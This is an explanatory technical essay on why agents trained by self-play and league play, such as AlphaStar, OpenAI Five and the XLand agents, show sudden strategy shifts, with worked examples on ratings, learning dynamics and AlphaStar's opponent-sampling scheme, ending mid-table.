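# Sudden strategy shifts in league and population self-play: AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and XLand

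## The three systems and what counts as a jump

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the XLand agents are AI systems that learned to play video games mostly by playing with copies of themselves or with other trained agents. DeepMind built AlphaStar for the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five for the team game Dota 2. DeepMind later trained the XLand agents on a huge family of short 3D games that a program generates. The work dates from 2018 to 2021, and all three teams published records of how their agents changed during training.

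Those records bear on an old question about AI, which is whether a system's ability grows smoothly enough for past tests to predict later results or sometimes jumps. Competitive training is a natural place to look for jumps because the opponents change while the agent learns, and a strategy that no opponent in the pool can counter may start winning at once. AlphaStar's league also included agents, called exploiters, that were trained solely to find such strategies.

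### How an agent learns by playing

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. The agent (the program that plays) observes the game, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and repeats this until the game ends. The part that picks the action is the policy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. In all three systems, that function is a neural network. OpenAI Five's has about 159 million adjustable numbers. The learning algorithm runs many games, compares each result with its prediction of how well the agent would do, and slightly adjusts the network's numbers so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely.

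*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the aim as maximising the expected value of Σ γ^t r_t. The reward at step t is r_t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

The three teams rewarded their agents differently. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) gave AlphaStar +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with some extra reward for following build orders from human games. OpenAI's agent received 5 for a win, but it also lost 1 when a hero died and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold during the game. An XLand agent gets 1 for every moment at which its goal is met and 0 otherwise.

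An agent learning a competitive game needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is the agent itself, in its current form or an earlier one. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* that self-play is attractive because the agent can improve without outside opponents or data from earlier games. The opponent is also always about as good as the learner, so the games stay informative. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an account for general readers, traces the idea back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992.

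In self-play, an agent can keep getting better at beating its current self while losing the ability to beat earlier versions of itself, a well-known problem that DeepMind calls forgetting. The usual remedy is to save snapshots, which are frozen copies of the agent from various points in training, and have the agent keep playing against some of them. OpenAI Five's training program, for example, added a copy of the current agent to the pool of past opponents every ten iterations. Snapshots are also useful for measurement, because a frozen copy's skill doesn't change, so a change in the results against it must come from the other player.

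### The three games

AlphaStar played the two-player version of StarCraft II. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and begins with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses to make more buildings and units and to develop new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. The game runs in real time. Players see enemy units only where their own units can see them, so an opponent may be preparing an attack or building a much larger economy out of view. Scouting takes units and attention. AlphaStar viewed the map through a movable camera, as a person does, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. A game lasts about ten minutes. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step.

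In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Games last about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game, one for every fourth frame. OpenAI used a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules handled routine tasks such as buying items.

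XLand has many games rather than one fixed game. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) build each task from a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a walled 3D landscape of floors and ramps, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in it. The game gives each player a goal made of simple conditions joined by "and" and "or". A goal might be to see the opponent, or to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one. If one player's goal is to see the other and the other's is to stay unseen, the game is hide and seek. Some tasks are purely competitive, some give the players a shared goal, and many mix the two. Each player gets a first-person view and a description of its own goal, but does not observe the other players' goals or its own reward. Every episode lasts two minutes.

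### How the teams trained their agents

The set-ups differ in more than the choice of opponents, as the table shows.

| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five | XLand agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | StarCraft II, one against one | Dota 2, five against five | Generated 3D games, up to three players |
| Starting point | Imitation of 971,000 human replays | Random play | Random play, then imitation of the previous generation's best agent |
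| What learns | Twelve agents at once | One policy, which controls all five heroes | A population of agents in each of five generations |
| Opponents or co-players | A league of current agents and snapshots | The current self in 80% of games, past versions in 20% | The best agents of earlier generations, plus idle and random players |
| Dedicated exploiters | Nine of the twelve learners | None | None |
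| What else changes during training | Little | Game version, rules and network | The tasks |
| Main measure of progress | Elo inside the league, MMR against people | TrueSkill | Scores relative to the best known agents |

Every agent in AlphaStar's league, the pool of learners and snapshots, started as a copy of a network trained to predict the moves of reasonably good human players. OpenAI Five started with random play. Berner and colleagues mention only one use of human game data, as a source of random variation in the items heroes buy. Training lasted ten months, during which the game or the network changed more than twenty times. In XLand, the training program also kept replacing tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent at that stage, and better agents in a population were copied over worse ones.

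Only AlphaStar used dedicated exploiters. Its three main agents, one per race, trained to beat all opponents. Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. OpenAI Five's past versions were sometimes difficult opponents, and XLand also brought back older agents as co-players. Each of these had been the best agent of its time, but none had been trained to exploit a particular opponent.

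These differences limit what a comparison of the three systems can prove. If AlphaStar's record has a different shape from OpenAI Five's, possible causes include the exploiters, the human replays, the different reward and the different game. To separate these causes, researchers need experiments that change one part and keep the rest the same.

### Three events that share a name

People who say that an agent's play "jumped" may mean any of three things.

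A **strength jump** is a rise in a rating or score much faster than the trend before it. A **strategy shift** is a rapid change in what the agent does, whether or not it becomes stronger. A **change of best response** is a change in which plan scores best against the current opponents. Game theorists call that plan the best response to those opponents.

The three often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. An invented game shows how they differ. Suppose each player follows one of three plans: attack early, defend, or invest in the economy and attack late. If both sides carry out their plans well, an early attack always beats investment, because the investor has no army yet. Investment always beats defence, because the defender falls behind, and defence always beats an early attack. Two players with the same plan each win half their games. This game is non-transitive, meaning that A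 beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

*Strength without the others.* An agent attacks early in every game, but clumsily. Its test opponents all invest, and they finish their first defensive tower four minutes in. With each day of training, the agent's soldiers arrive one second sooner. On Monday they arrive at 4:01 and run into the tower. On Wednesday they arrive at 3:59 and win. The agent's win rate has risen from near zero to near 100% in two days, though its behavior has barely changed. The best plan against these opponents hasn't changed either, since a well-executed early attack was the right reply from the start.

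*Strategy without the others.* In this example, the test opponents are an equal mix of the three plans. An agent that attacks early beats the investors, loses to the defenders and splits its games with the other early attackers, so it wins 50% overall. Within an afternoon it switches to investing. It now beats the defenders, loses to the attackers and splits its games with the other investors, so it still wins 50%. Replays would show a completely different style of play, but the agent's rating doesn't change. Each of the three plans wins 50% against this mix, both before and after the switch.

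*The winning plan can change on its own.* Suppose a pool contains only investors and defenders, and the share of defenders, d, rises as more snapshots of a defending agent join. An early attack wins a share 1 − d of its games against the pool, and investing wins d + (1 − d)/2, so the two plans do equally well when d is one third. At 30% defenders, the early attack is better, winning 70% of games against 65% for investing. At 36%, investing is better, with 68% against 64%. No agent has changed its play, and every agent's rating against a fixed set of test opponents is the same, but the best response to the pool is now investing, and a learner that joins at this point has a different strategy to learn.

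A rating curve can reveal jumps in strength. Detecting a strategy shift requires a record of behaviour, such as which units an agent builds, and a change in the winning plan appears only in a table of who beats whom. Vinyals and colleagues published all three kinds of evidence for AlphaStar. OpenAI Five has a detailed rating curve, but the account of its style rests largely on human players' comments, and Berner and colleagues call the style difficult to analyse rigorously.

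### Ratings and win rates

A rating is a number that analysts fit to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the AlphaStar paper uses two different ones. In its chart of the training run, the "elite" bot, the strongest ordinary computer opponent that comes with the game, has a rating of 0. In its charts of smaller experiments, a bot that never does anything has a rating of 0, and the elite bot has a rating of 603. Ratings in the training-run chart therefore can't be compared directly with ratings in the other charts.

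The size of a point varies as well. In chess, which made the Elo system famous, a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. The AlphaStar team kept the name and the 400 but printed this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's, and e is about 2.718. The chess formula has 10 in the place of e. With e, a lead of 400 gives 1/(1 + 1/e), or about 73%.

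The AlphaStar team may not have calculated its ratings with the printed formula, which uses e and gives a 73% win rate for a 400-point gap. The same equation includes an approximation based on the bell curve that gives 84% for that gap, so its two sides disagree. In one of the smaller experiments, an agent trained purely by imitation has a rating of 936, which is 333 points above the elite bot. The formula with e converts that gap to a 70% win rate, while the chess formula gives 87%. The paper reports an 87% win rate for an imitation-trained agent against that bot. This only hints that the ratings follow the chess scale, because the rating and the win rate may belong to slightly different agents. DeepMind's own manuscript of *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* has the same e, so the journal's typesetting did not introduce it. A 400-point gap on AlphaStar's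 training curve can be read as a 73% win rate, as printed, though the true figure may be as high as 91%.

Against people, AlphaStar had a rating on the game's official server in a third unit, MMR, where a lead of 400 means about 76%.

OpenAI used TrueSkill, a rating system with much larger points. A gap of about 8.3 corresponds to an 80% win rate, and a gap of 10 to about 85%. Random play is rated 0, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions is rated 254. That range covers roughly thirty steps of 8.3, like a ladder of thirty-one players in which each beats the one below 80% of the time. To rate a new version, OpenAI ran 750 games between it and reference agents of similar strength, which took about two hours. The rating curve therefore doesn't show changes that came and went faster than that. It is also biased somewhat toward later versions, because OpenAI tested every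 version on the newest edition of the game, and only the later ones had trained on it.

A rating of this kind cannot fully represent a non-transitive game. If one early attacker, one defender and one investor from the invented game play a tournament, all three get the same rating. Equal ratings predict that each player has an even chance of beating the others, but the outcome of every game between these players is certain.

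Even when ratings work perfectly, the same progress can look steady or sudden. Suppose an agent starts 800 Elo points below an unchanging opponent and gains exactly 20 points a day for 80 days, ending 800 points above it. The table gives the agent's chance of winning a single game and a best-of-five match under the formula with e, and its chance of winning a single game on the chess scale.

| Day | Rating gap | One game | Best of five | One game, chess scale |
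|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | −400 | 27% | 12% | 9% |
| 40 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | +400 | 73% | 88% | 91% |
| 80 | +800 | 88% | 99% | 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line, and the single-game win rate follows a gentle S-curve. The best-of-five win rate follows a much steeper S-curve, rising nearly twice as fast as the single-game rate in the middle of the climb. (The calculation treats the five games as independent, so it overstates the chances of an agent whose human opponent learns from one game to the next.) Someone who saw only the match results would conclude that the agent was hopeless for three weeks, became very hard to beat over the next forty days and then levelled off. Public demonstrations are usually matches of several games. AlphaStar's first professional opponents played five-game series, and OpenAI Five played the world champions in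 a best of three.

A yes-or-no test makes gradual improvement look even more sudden. If the test is whether the agent beats this opponent more often than not, the answer is no for the first 40 days and yes from then on. The AlphaStar team used this kind of test for one of its charts, with 17 held-out strategies and a pass mark of more than 80 wins in 160 games. So an agent's line on that chart can move only in steps of about six percentage points, however smoothly the agent improves.

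It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss a real jump. If the agent in the table, already 800 points ahead, gained another 400 overnight, it would make twenty days' progress in one, which is a jump in strength by any standard. But its win rate against the old opponent would rise only from 88% to 95%, a difference that thirty test games would probably miss. A large pool of opponents can also hide a jump. AlphaStar's league grew to almost 900 players, so an agent that went from losing every game against one of them to winning every game would raise its average win rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers have had a similar argument over sudden abilities in language models. In either field, a report of a jump means little unless it names the measure and, for games, the opponent.

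## Why competing learners can change strategy suddenly

In the invented game of attackers, defenders and investors, the best plan changed as soon as the share of defenders passed one third. That gives a learner in the pool a reason to change its play, but whether it does so at once, after a long delay or never depends on how it learns and what the new plan requires. Theorists have worked out these cases mostly in games small enough to work through by hand.

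### Small changes in the opponent, complete changes in the reply

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the opponent plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, paper averages 0.34 − 0.33 = 0.01 a game, rock averages 0, and scissors averages −0.01. The best response is to play paper every time. If the opponent then shifts one percentage point of its play from rock to paper, the best response becomes playing scissors every time.

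The best reply changes completely, but the score barely changes. A player who missed the switch and stuck with paper would score 0 a game instead of 0.01. The same is true in larger games, because the old and new replies score equally well at the switching point. A learner that switches there gains almost nothing against the opponents that made it switch, but its results against others may change a great deal. For example, switching from paper to scissors turns every game against someone who always plays rock from a win into a loss. A change in the best response can therefore cause a large shift in strategy with no jump in strength, or with an apparent jump that depends entirely on the choice of test opponents.

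Naive self-play, in which an agent trains only against its latest self, can make these flips repeat in a cycle. A version that always plays rock trains its successor to play paper, paper leads to scissors, and scissors leads back to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so by that measure the agent keeps improving. But the fourth version is identical to the first, and every version wins as often as it loses against a test panel with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players. Vinyals and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on naive self-play in StarCraft, because it learns fast but may cycle indefinitely.

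George Brown proposed fictitious play as a remedy in 1951. The player replies to the average of all past play instead of the latest move. Suppose a player does this against its own record in rock-paper-scissors, starting with one rock and keeping its current move whenever two moves tie. It plays 1 rock, then 3 papers, 6 scissors and 9 rocks, and each later run is three moves longer than the one before. The record drifts towards one third of each move. The best response to the record still earns 0.21 a game after 19 rounds, but only about 0.05 after 316. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average converges to a Nash mixture, a mix that no other strategy can beat on average.

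The average settles down, but the player still commits to a single move in every round, and each switch is as complete as it was in the naive loop. The switches come further apart because new evidence has to outweigh a longer history. The counterpart in agent training is to play against a uniform mix of all earlier versions. AlphaStar's league used a variant, PFSP, that favours opponents the learner has trouble beating. If the analogy holds, a large store of snapshots should make strategy shifts rarer but just as abrupt.

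### A better strategy that the agent hardly ever tries

A real learner can only move toward the best response gradually, and if it almost never uses the better strategy, the change may take a long time to show.

Let x be the share of games in which an agent uses a new strategy, and let d be the strategy's advantage, its average score minus that of the old strategy. If the old strategy scores b, the agent's overall average is b + dx, and the new strategy beats that average by d(1 − x). Suppose each strategy's share grows in proportion to its lead over the average. Then

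dx/dt = d·x(1 − x)

Biologists use the same equation for the spread of a useful gene. Growth is slow near x = 0, where there is little of the new strategy to multiply, and near x = 1, where there is little of the old one left to replace. The log odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), rise in a straight line with slope d, so the time between any two shares is the difference in their log odds divided by d. Going from 0.1% to 10% takes 4.7/d, and from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/d. A strategy that starts at one in a million takes 11.6/d to reach 10%.

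If time is measured in days and the new strategy wins 70% of its games where the old one wins 50%, then d is 0.2. Starting from a share of one in a million, the new strategy takes 58 days to reach 10%, while the agent's win rate rises only from 50% to 52%. Over the next 22 days the win rate climbs to 68%. A win-rate chart would show a plateau followed by a jump in strength, even though nothing special happened on day 58. Anyone plotting the log odds of the new strategy would have seen a straight line from the start and could have predicted the climb weeks ahead.

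Agents that learn by policy gradient, the family of methods behind all three game projects, can wait far longer. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a number for each strategy, its preference, and a function called softmax turns the preferences into probabilities. Learning moves the preferences in whatever direction raises the expected score. With two strategies, let z be the difference between their preferences, so that x = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected score is b + dx, and its slope with respect to z is d·x(1 − x). So z, which is the same thing as the log odds, no longer climbs at the constant speed d. It climbs at d·x(1 − x), and the share follows

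dx/dt = d·x²(1 − x)²

The additional x has a simple cause. An agent that rarely tries a strategy rarely gets any evidence in its favour.

| | Simple growth equation | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| From one in a million to 10% | 11.6/d | about 1,000,000/d |
| From 0.1% to 10% | 4.7/d | about 1,000/d |
| From 10% to 90% | 4.4/d | about 27/d |

The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Under the simple growth equation, a strategy that starts at 0.1% spends about as long reaching 10% as it then does taking over. Under policy gradient, reaching 10% takes nearly 38 times as long as the takeover, or nearly 38,000 times as long if the strategy starts at one in a million. Practical algorithms differ from plain policy gradient in many ways. One well-known correction, the natural gradient, divides out the factor x(1 − x), which restores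 the simple growth equation. The table gives two reference cases, and a given system may not lie between them.

Policy gradient also affects which improvement comes first. Suppose the usual plan wins 50% of games. Plan A wins 60%, and the agent uses it in 1% of games. Plan B wins 80%, but the agent uses it in only 0.01%. The push on each preference is roughly the plan's share times its lead over the average, which gives 0.001 for A and 0.00003 for B. A takes over while B's share is still about one in 10,000. B then takes a long time to grow, because its share is tiny and its lead over the average has shrunk. The agent's rating would climb twice, with a long flat stretch in between. Under the simple growth equation, B would have matched the old plan's share first, after 31 units of time against 46 for A. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (Geodesic, 2026) calls this kind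 of dependence on the starting point "rich-get-richer". The starting point matters when comparing the three projects, because AlphaStar started with a repertoire of human strategies and OpenAI Five started with none.

The equations treat x as a smooth quantity, but an agent plays a finite number of games. If it learns from batches of 10,000 games and a strategy is played in one game in a million, the strategy appears in about one batch in a hundred. Until it appears, the agent learns nothing about it, so the timing of its eventual climb depends partly on luck.

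*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and success. For a trait that an action either has or lacks, that covariance is d·x(1 − x), which is the growth equation again. It is zero if no sampled action has the trait. In the paper's simplest experiment, an agent chose from a small set of actions and was rewarded according to a hidden quality of each action. The trait did not affect the reward but was correlated with the hidden quality, to a degree that the experimenters varied. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively. Similarly, if game records show that an agent started building a new unit in the same week that its rating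 climbed, the unit may have had nothing to do with the climb.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general method. Its Trait Selection Decomposition measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several training set-ups and models. A measured pressure is like the slope of a curve at one point. It indicates which way a trait is heading and how fast, possibly well before the trait shows up in a score. Predicting when a shift will happen also requires assuming that the pressure will stay the same or change in a known way. That assumption is shaky in self-play because the opponents are learning too, and d may shrink, grow or change sign from one week to the next.

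### Strategies that lose until the agent can play them well

In a complicated game, unlike in the cases so far, a new strategy usually isn't better the first time an agent tries it. Vinyals and colleagues describe a StarCraft agent that has learned to build ground units and handle them well in combat. If it builds aircraft instead and uses them clumsily, it loses more often. To learn that aircraft are worth building, it would have to build them and handle them skilfully, through a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Random variation in its play will almost never produce such a sequence.

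Suppose, for example, that a ground army wins 50% of its games. An air attack wins 90% of its games if five things all go right (enough gas, the right buildings, the right aircraft, good control and good choice of targets) and 10% otherwise. If each goes right with probability q, independently of the others, the air attack wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8q⁵.

| q, reliability of each skill | Air attack wins |
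|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 87% | 50% |
| 95% | 72% |

When its success rate at each skill is below about 87%, the agent does better by staying on the ground. Its advantage d from switching to air attacks is negative, so further training of the same kind makes those attacks rarer and gives the agent less practice at the skills it lacks. But if something else raises the five skills from 80% to 95%, the air attack goes from a poor choice to a very good one, even though no single skill improved dramatically.

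Delay of this kind can arise even when failed attempts cost nothing. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, whose title refers to the practice of rewarding an animal for partial steps towards a trick, analyses a simple learner that makes T yes-or-no decisions in a row and earns a reward only if all of them are right. In that 2024 paper, R measures how closely the learner's rule matches the correct one, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Early in training, R grows at a speed proportional to

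(1/2 + R/π)^(T − 1)

At R = 0, every extra decision halves the speed. A task with 20 decisions starts about 524,000 times more slowly than a task with one. Progress then feeds on itself. By the time R reaches 0.5, the learner gets each decision right two times in three instead of one in two, and on the 20-decision task it learns nearly 180 times as fast as at the start. (This follows from the paper's fuller formula, without a correction that is small when the learning rate is small.)

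AlphaStar used human data to overcome the barrier. Training started each agent from human replays and penalized it whenever its choices drifted from those of the imitation-trained network, which kept human ways of playing within reach throughout. OpenAI Five's small rewards for gold and other intermediate gains serve a similar purpose because they reinforce partial success. Opponents can also remove the barrier. If they stop building anti-aircraft weapons, even a clumsy air attack may win 55% of the time, and a strategy that training had been suppressing starts to spread. An exploiter is more likely than a main agent to find such an opening because it needs to beat only one kind of opponent.

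Some strategies also improve faster with practice than others. *Physics of RL* (2026), a toy model of how AI systems might come to pursue reward for its own sake, uses the term "learnability" for this. Suppose a strategy starts 0.1 behind the old one, gains 0.01 a day with practice, and has an initial share of 0.1%. By the growth equation, its share shrinks for ten days, reaches 10% after 42 days and reaches 90% only about 12 days later. With a constant advantage, the rise from 10% to 90% would take nearly as long as the rise from 0.1% to 10%, so improvement with practice makes the change look sharper. This calculation assumes that the strategy improves on schedule even while the agent hardly uses it. That is plausible only if the agent can practise the same skills in other situations, as XLand's agents could when different games required the same movements.

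### How the game itself limits or encourages cycling

Whether a new strategy makes an agent stronger or merely different depends on the game. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) represents a population of agents geometrically, using the table of their results against each other. The table splits into a transitive part, which a single rating per agent can express, and a cyclic part, which such ratings cannot express.

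An example with three players shows how results split into ratings and a loop. A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. Averaging each player's results, with 0 for a game against itself, gives ratings of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. From these ratings, A should beat B by 1, B should beat C by 1, and A should beat C by 2. Subtracting those predictions from the real results leaves a rock-paper-scissors loop in which each player beats the next by 3. C beats A despite its lower rating because the loop gives C 3 points, more than the 2-point gap in ratings. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) gives a shortcut for calculating the loop's share of a result, which is to add the margins around the loop that a pair forms with a third player, then average over every possible third player. For A and B, choosing C gives 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and choosing A or B again gives 0, so the average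 is 9/3 = 3.

How cyclic a set of results looks also depends on which players are in the pool. In one simple game, players sit around the rim of a clock, and each beats everyone less than six hours clockwise from it. Players at twelve, one and two o'clock form a strict ladder, with twelve on top. A newcomer at half past seven beats the players at twelve and one but loses to the player at two, the weakest of the three, so the four players no longer form a ladder. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proves the general rule for such games, called disc games. Apart from borderline cases, the game is fully cyclic if the players surround the centre and fully transitive if they do not. A training run can therefore look like steady progress up a ladder until a single new agent, perhaps an exploiter, exposes a cycle.

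Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The bottom contains the few strategies that lose to everything. The middle is wide because it contains many styles that counter one another. Towards the top there are fewer styles, and skill decides most games.

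Their theorem about the wide middle applies to games they call n-bit communicative, in which each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Any such game contains a cycle of about 2^n strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern of results among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, and ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota at least 36,000. The proof gives every strategy a number, which it spells out in its opening moves. Each player reads the other's number and looks up the pair in a prearranged table, and whichever player the table marks as the loser deliberately loses. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play like this. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a learner to spend its time in these cycles.

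The more direct support is empirical, since the team found the spinning-top shape in all nine real games it examined. This shape also explains why a pool of opponents helps. Suppose a weak layer of a game contains three strategies that beat one another in a circle, and every strategy in the next layer beats all three. A learner that faces one opponent at a time can cycle through the weak layer forever. If its pool holds all three, only a strategy from a higher layer can beat the whole pool. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version, in which the learner keeps replacing a member of the pool with a strategy that beats every current member. In a layered game, this process converges if the pool has at least as many strategies as the lowest layer it still occupies. No real pool could meet that condition for cycles of 2^36,000 strategies. In practice, the number that matters is how many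 different styles the learning algorithm tends to find, which the theorem does not determine.

If the hypothesis is right, agents of medium strength should change style often without getting much stronger, and the best agents should have fewer equally good styles to switch to.

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a training method that deals with cycles explicitly. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) describes PSRO as keeping a pool of policies for each player and a table of their results against one another. The method uses the table to compute a mixture of the opponent's policies, usually the Nash mixture. It then trains one new policy to score as high as possible against that mixture, adds the policy to the pool, and repeats.

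In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO's pool contains only rock, the best response is paper, which scores 1 against the pool. Paper beats rock, so the Nash mixture of the two is all paper, and the best response to that is scissors, which also scores 1. With all three in the pool, the mixture is one third of each, and no response scores more than 0. PSRO thus reaches the equilibrium in two additions, while fictitious play was still approaching it after 316 rounds. Each addition is a complete change of strategy, because PSRO adds whole policies by design. In a large game, each addition takes a full training run and yields only an approximate best response. Adding a policy that beats the current mixture may also help little if it resembles those already in the pool, so Balduzzi and colleagues designed a variant, PSRO_rN, to produce a wider range of strategies. Like PSRO, AlphaStar's league trained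 against a chosen mixture, but its twelve learners trained side by side and updated continuously.

### What to look for in a training record

The mechanisms leave different traces, and a project that kept its snapshots can look for them long after training has ended.

| Mechanism | Strength against fixed opponents | Behaviour | A check with old snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response flips | Little lasting change | Fast change, sometimes back to an old style | The new version loses to some earlier ones |
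| Rare strategy takes over | Long plateau, then an S-shaped climb | The new strategy appears in a few games well before the climb | Its log odds rise from one snapshot to the next |
| Several skills needed at once | Flat, then a steep climb | The separate skills improve before the full strategy appears | An early snapshot loses if forced to use the strategy, and a late one wins |
| Wide middle of the spinning top | Slow rise | Many styles at middling strength, fewer later | The table of who beats whom contains fewer loops among later agents |

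A single change may leave several of these traces. For instance, a rare strategy can gain its advantage when the best response flips and then take over much later.

The theory is harder to apply to large neural networks than the small examples suggest. In the softmax calculation, each strategy has its own preference, and changing one affects the others only through their shares. A neural network uses the same weights for every strategy. Practice with ground units may teach it some of what it needs for aircraft, or may erase what it knew about them, so the million-to-one waits in the table could be far too long or too short. There is also no agreed way to divide a network's play into strategies. Two analysts will measure different shares and takeover times for the same agent if one counts "air attack" as a single strategy and the other counts six kinds of air attack.

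Another difficulty is that growth equations of this family usually average out the randomness in exploration, in the game and in the updates (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026). They therefore describe the general trend, whereas AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and XLand each provide essentially one large run. If a strategy began to spread rapidly on day 20 of such a run, we cannot use the equations to determine whether it would have done so on day 10 or day 40 with different random numbers.

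The convergence results also hold only under narrow conditions. The guarantee for fictitious play covers two-player zero-sum games with exact best responses. It applies to the average of all past play, but a project enters a single final network in a match. StarCraft comes closest to the guarantee's conditions. Many XLand games have three players or partly shared goals, so the guarantee does not cover them.

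## AlphaStar's league and its 44-day training record

AlphaStar's league had twelve learners, nine of them exploiters, and trained for 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues published charts of the agents' ratings, their results against one another and the units they built. Some patterns in those charts follow directly from the league's rules.

### Twelve learners and almost 900 snapshots

Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, and all four started from the same imitation network. Each learner drew on 16,000 simultaneous games and processed about 50,000 steps a second, where a step is one observation and the action that follows it. A central program, the coordinator, kept a running estimate of how often every player beat every other and used it to assign opponents. By the end, saved snapshots had brought the league to almost 900 players.

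The roles differ in their opponents, in when the program saves a snapshot and in what happens to the learner afterwards.

| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% PFSP over all snapshots, 15% PFSP over forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their earlier snapshots while the exploiter is losing badly | PFSP over all snapshots |
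| Saved | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset to the imitation network after saving | Never | Always | With a 25% chance |

A forgotten opponent is an old main-agent snapshot that the main agent used to beat and no longer can. An open-source version of the league, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, shows how the 15% share works. The program first looks for a past main exploiter that beats the main agent more than 70% of the time. If there is none, it looks for an old main-agent snapshot that the main agent fails to beat reliably. If it finds neither, the main agent plays a current main agent, so a main agent with no known weaknesses spends half its time in self-play.

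At 50,000 steps a second, 2 billion steps take about 11 hours and 4 billion take about 22. A main exploiter has less than a day to go from imitating people to beating agents that may have trained for weeks before it starts again. A league exploiter lasts four saves on average, or about two days. Vinyals and colleagues reset the exploiters to encourage variety, and accept that the resulting specialists may be easy to beat.

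A newly reset exploiter would lose almost every game against a strong main agent and learn little from the losses. So while its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against earlier snapshots of the main agents, facing those near its own level more often.

### How one discovery can take over the training schedule

Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) gives each snapshot a weight that depends on x, the learner's win rate against it. A snapshot's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The league used two weightings:

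(1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that the learner finds hardest

x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength

The first weighting is the default, and the second suits agents early in training. Suppose a new main exploiter wins 50% of its games against one old snapshot, 10% against another and 1% against a third. The second weighting gives these snapshots weights of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.0099, so the exploiter plays them in 71%, 26% and 3% of these games. As it improves, it plays the harder snapshots more often.

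The default weighting can change a main agent's training very quickly. Suppose a main agent beats each of 100 snapshots 98% of the time, and then an exploiter joins that beats the main agent 90% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues do not give their value of p in the paper, so this example uses p = 2. Each old snapshot has a weight of (1 − 0.98)² = 0.0004, so all 100 together have a weight of 0.04. The exploiter has a weight of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. Its share of the PFSP games is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.04), or about 95%. With uniform sampling, it would get 1 game in 101, or about 1%.

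PFSP over all snapshots covers half of a main agent's games, so this new opponent now accounts for almost 48% of the agent's schedule. If the opponent is a main exploiter, it also gets most of the 15% set aside for forgotten opponents and past exploiters, which brings its total to about 63%. As soon as the coordinator has a fair estimate of the new opponent's strength, the main agent's win rate in the PFSP half drops from 98% to 14%, even though the main agent plays as well as before.

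Whether the main agent then changes its play depends on what other plans are available. Suppose a counter-plan wins 70% of games against the exploiter but only 90% against the older snapshots. The table shows how each plan would score in the PFSP games under different ways of choosing opponents.

| Choice of snapshots | Exploiter's share | Current plan wins | Counter-plan wins |
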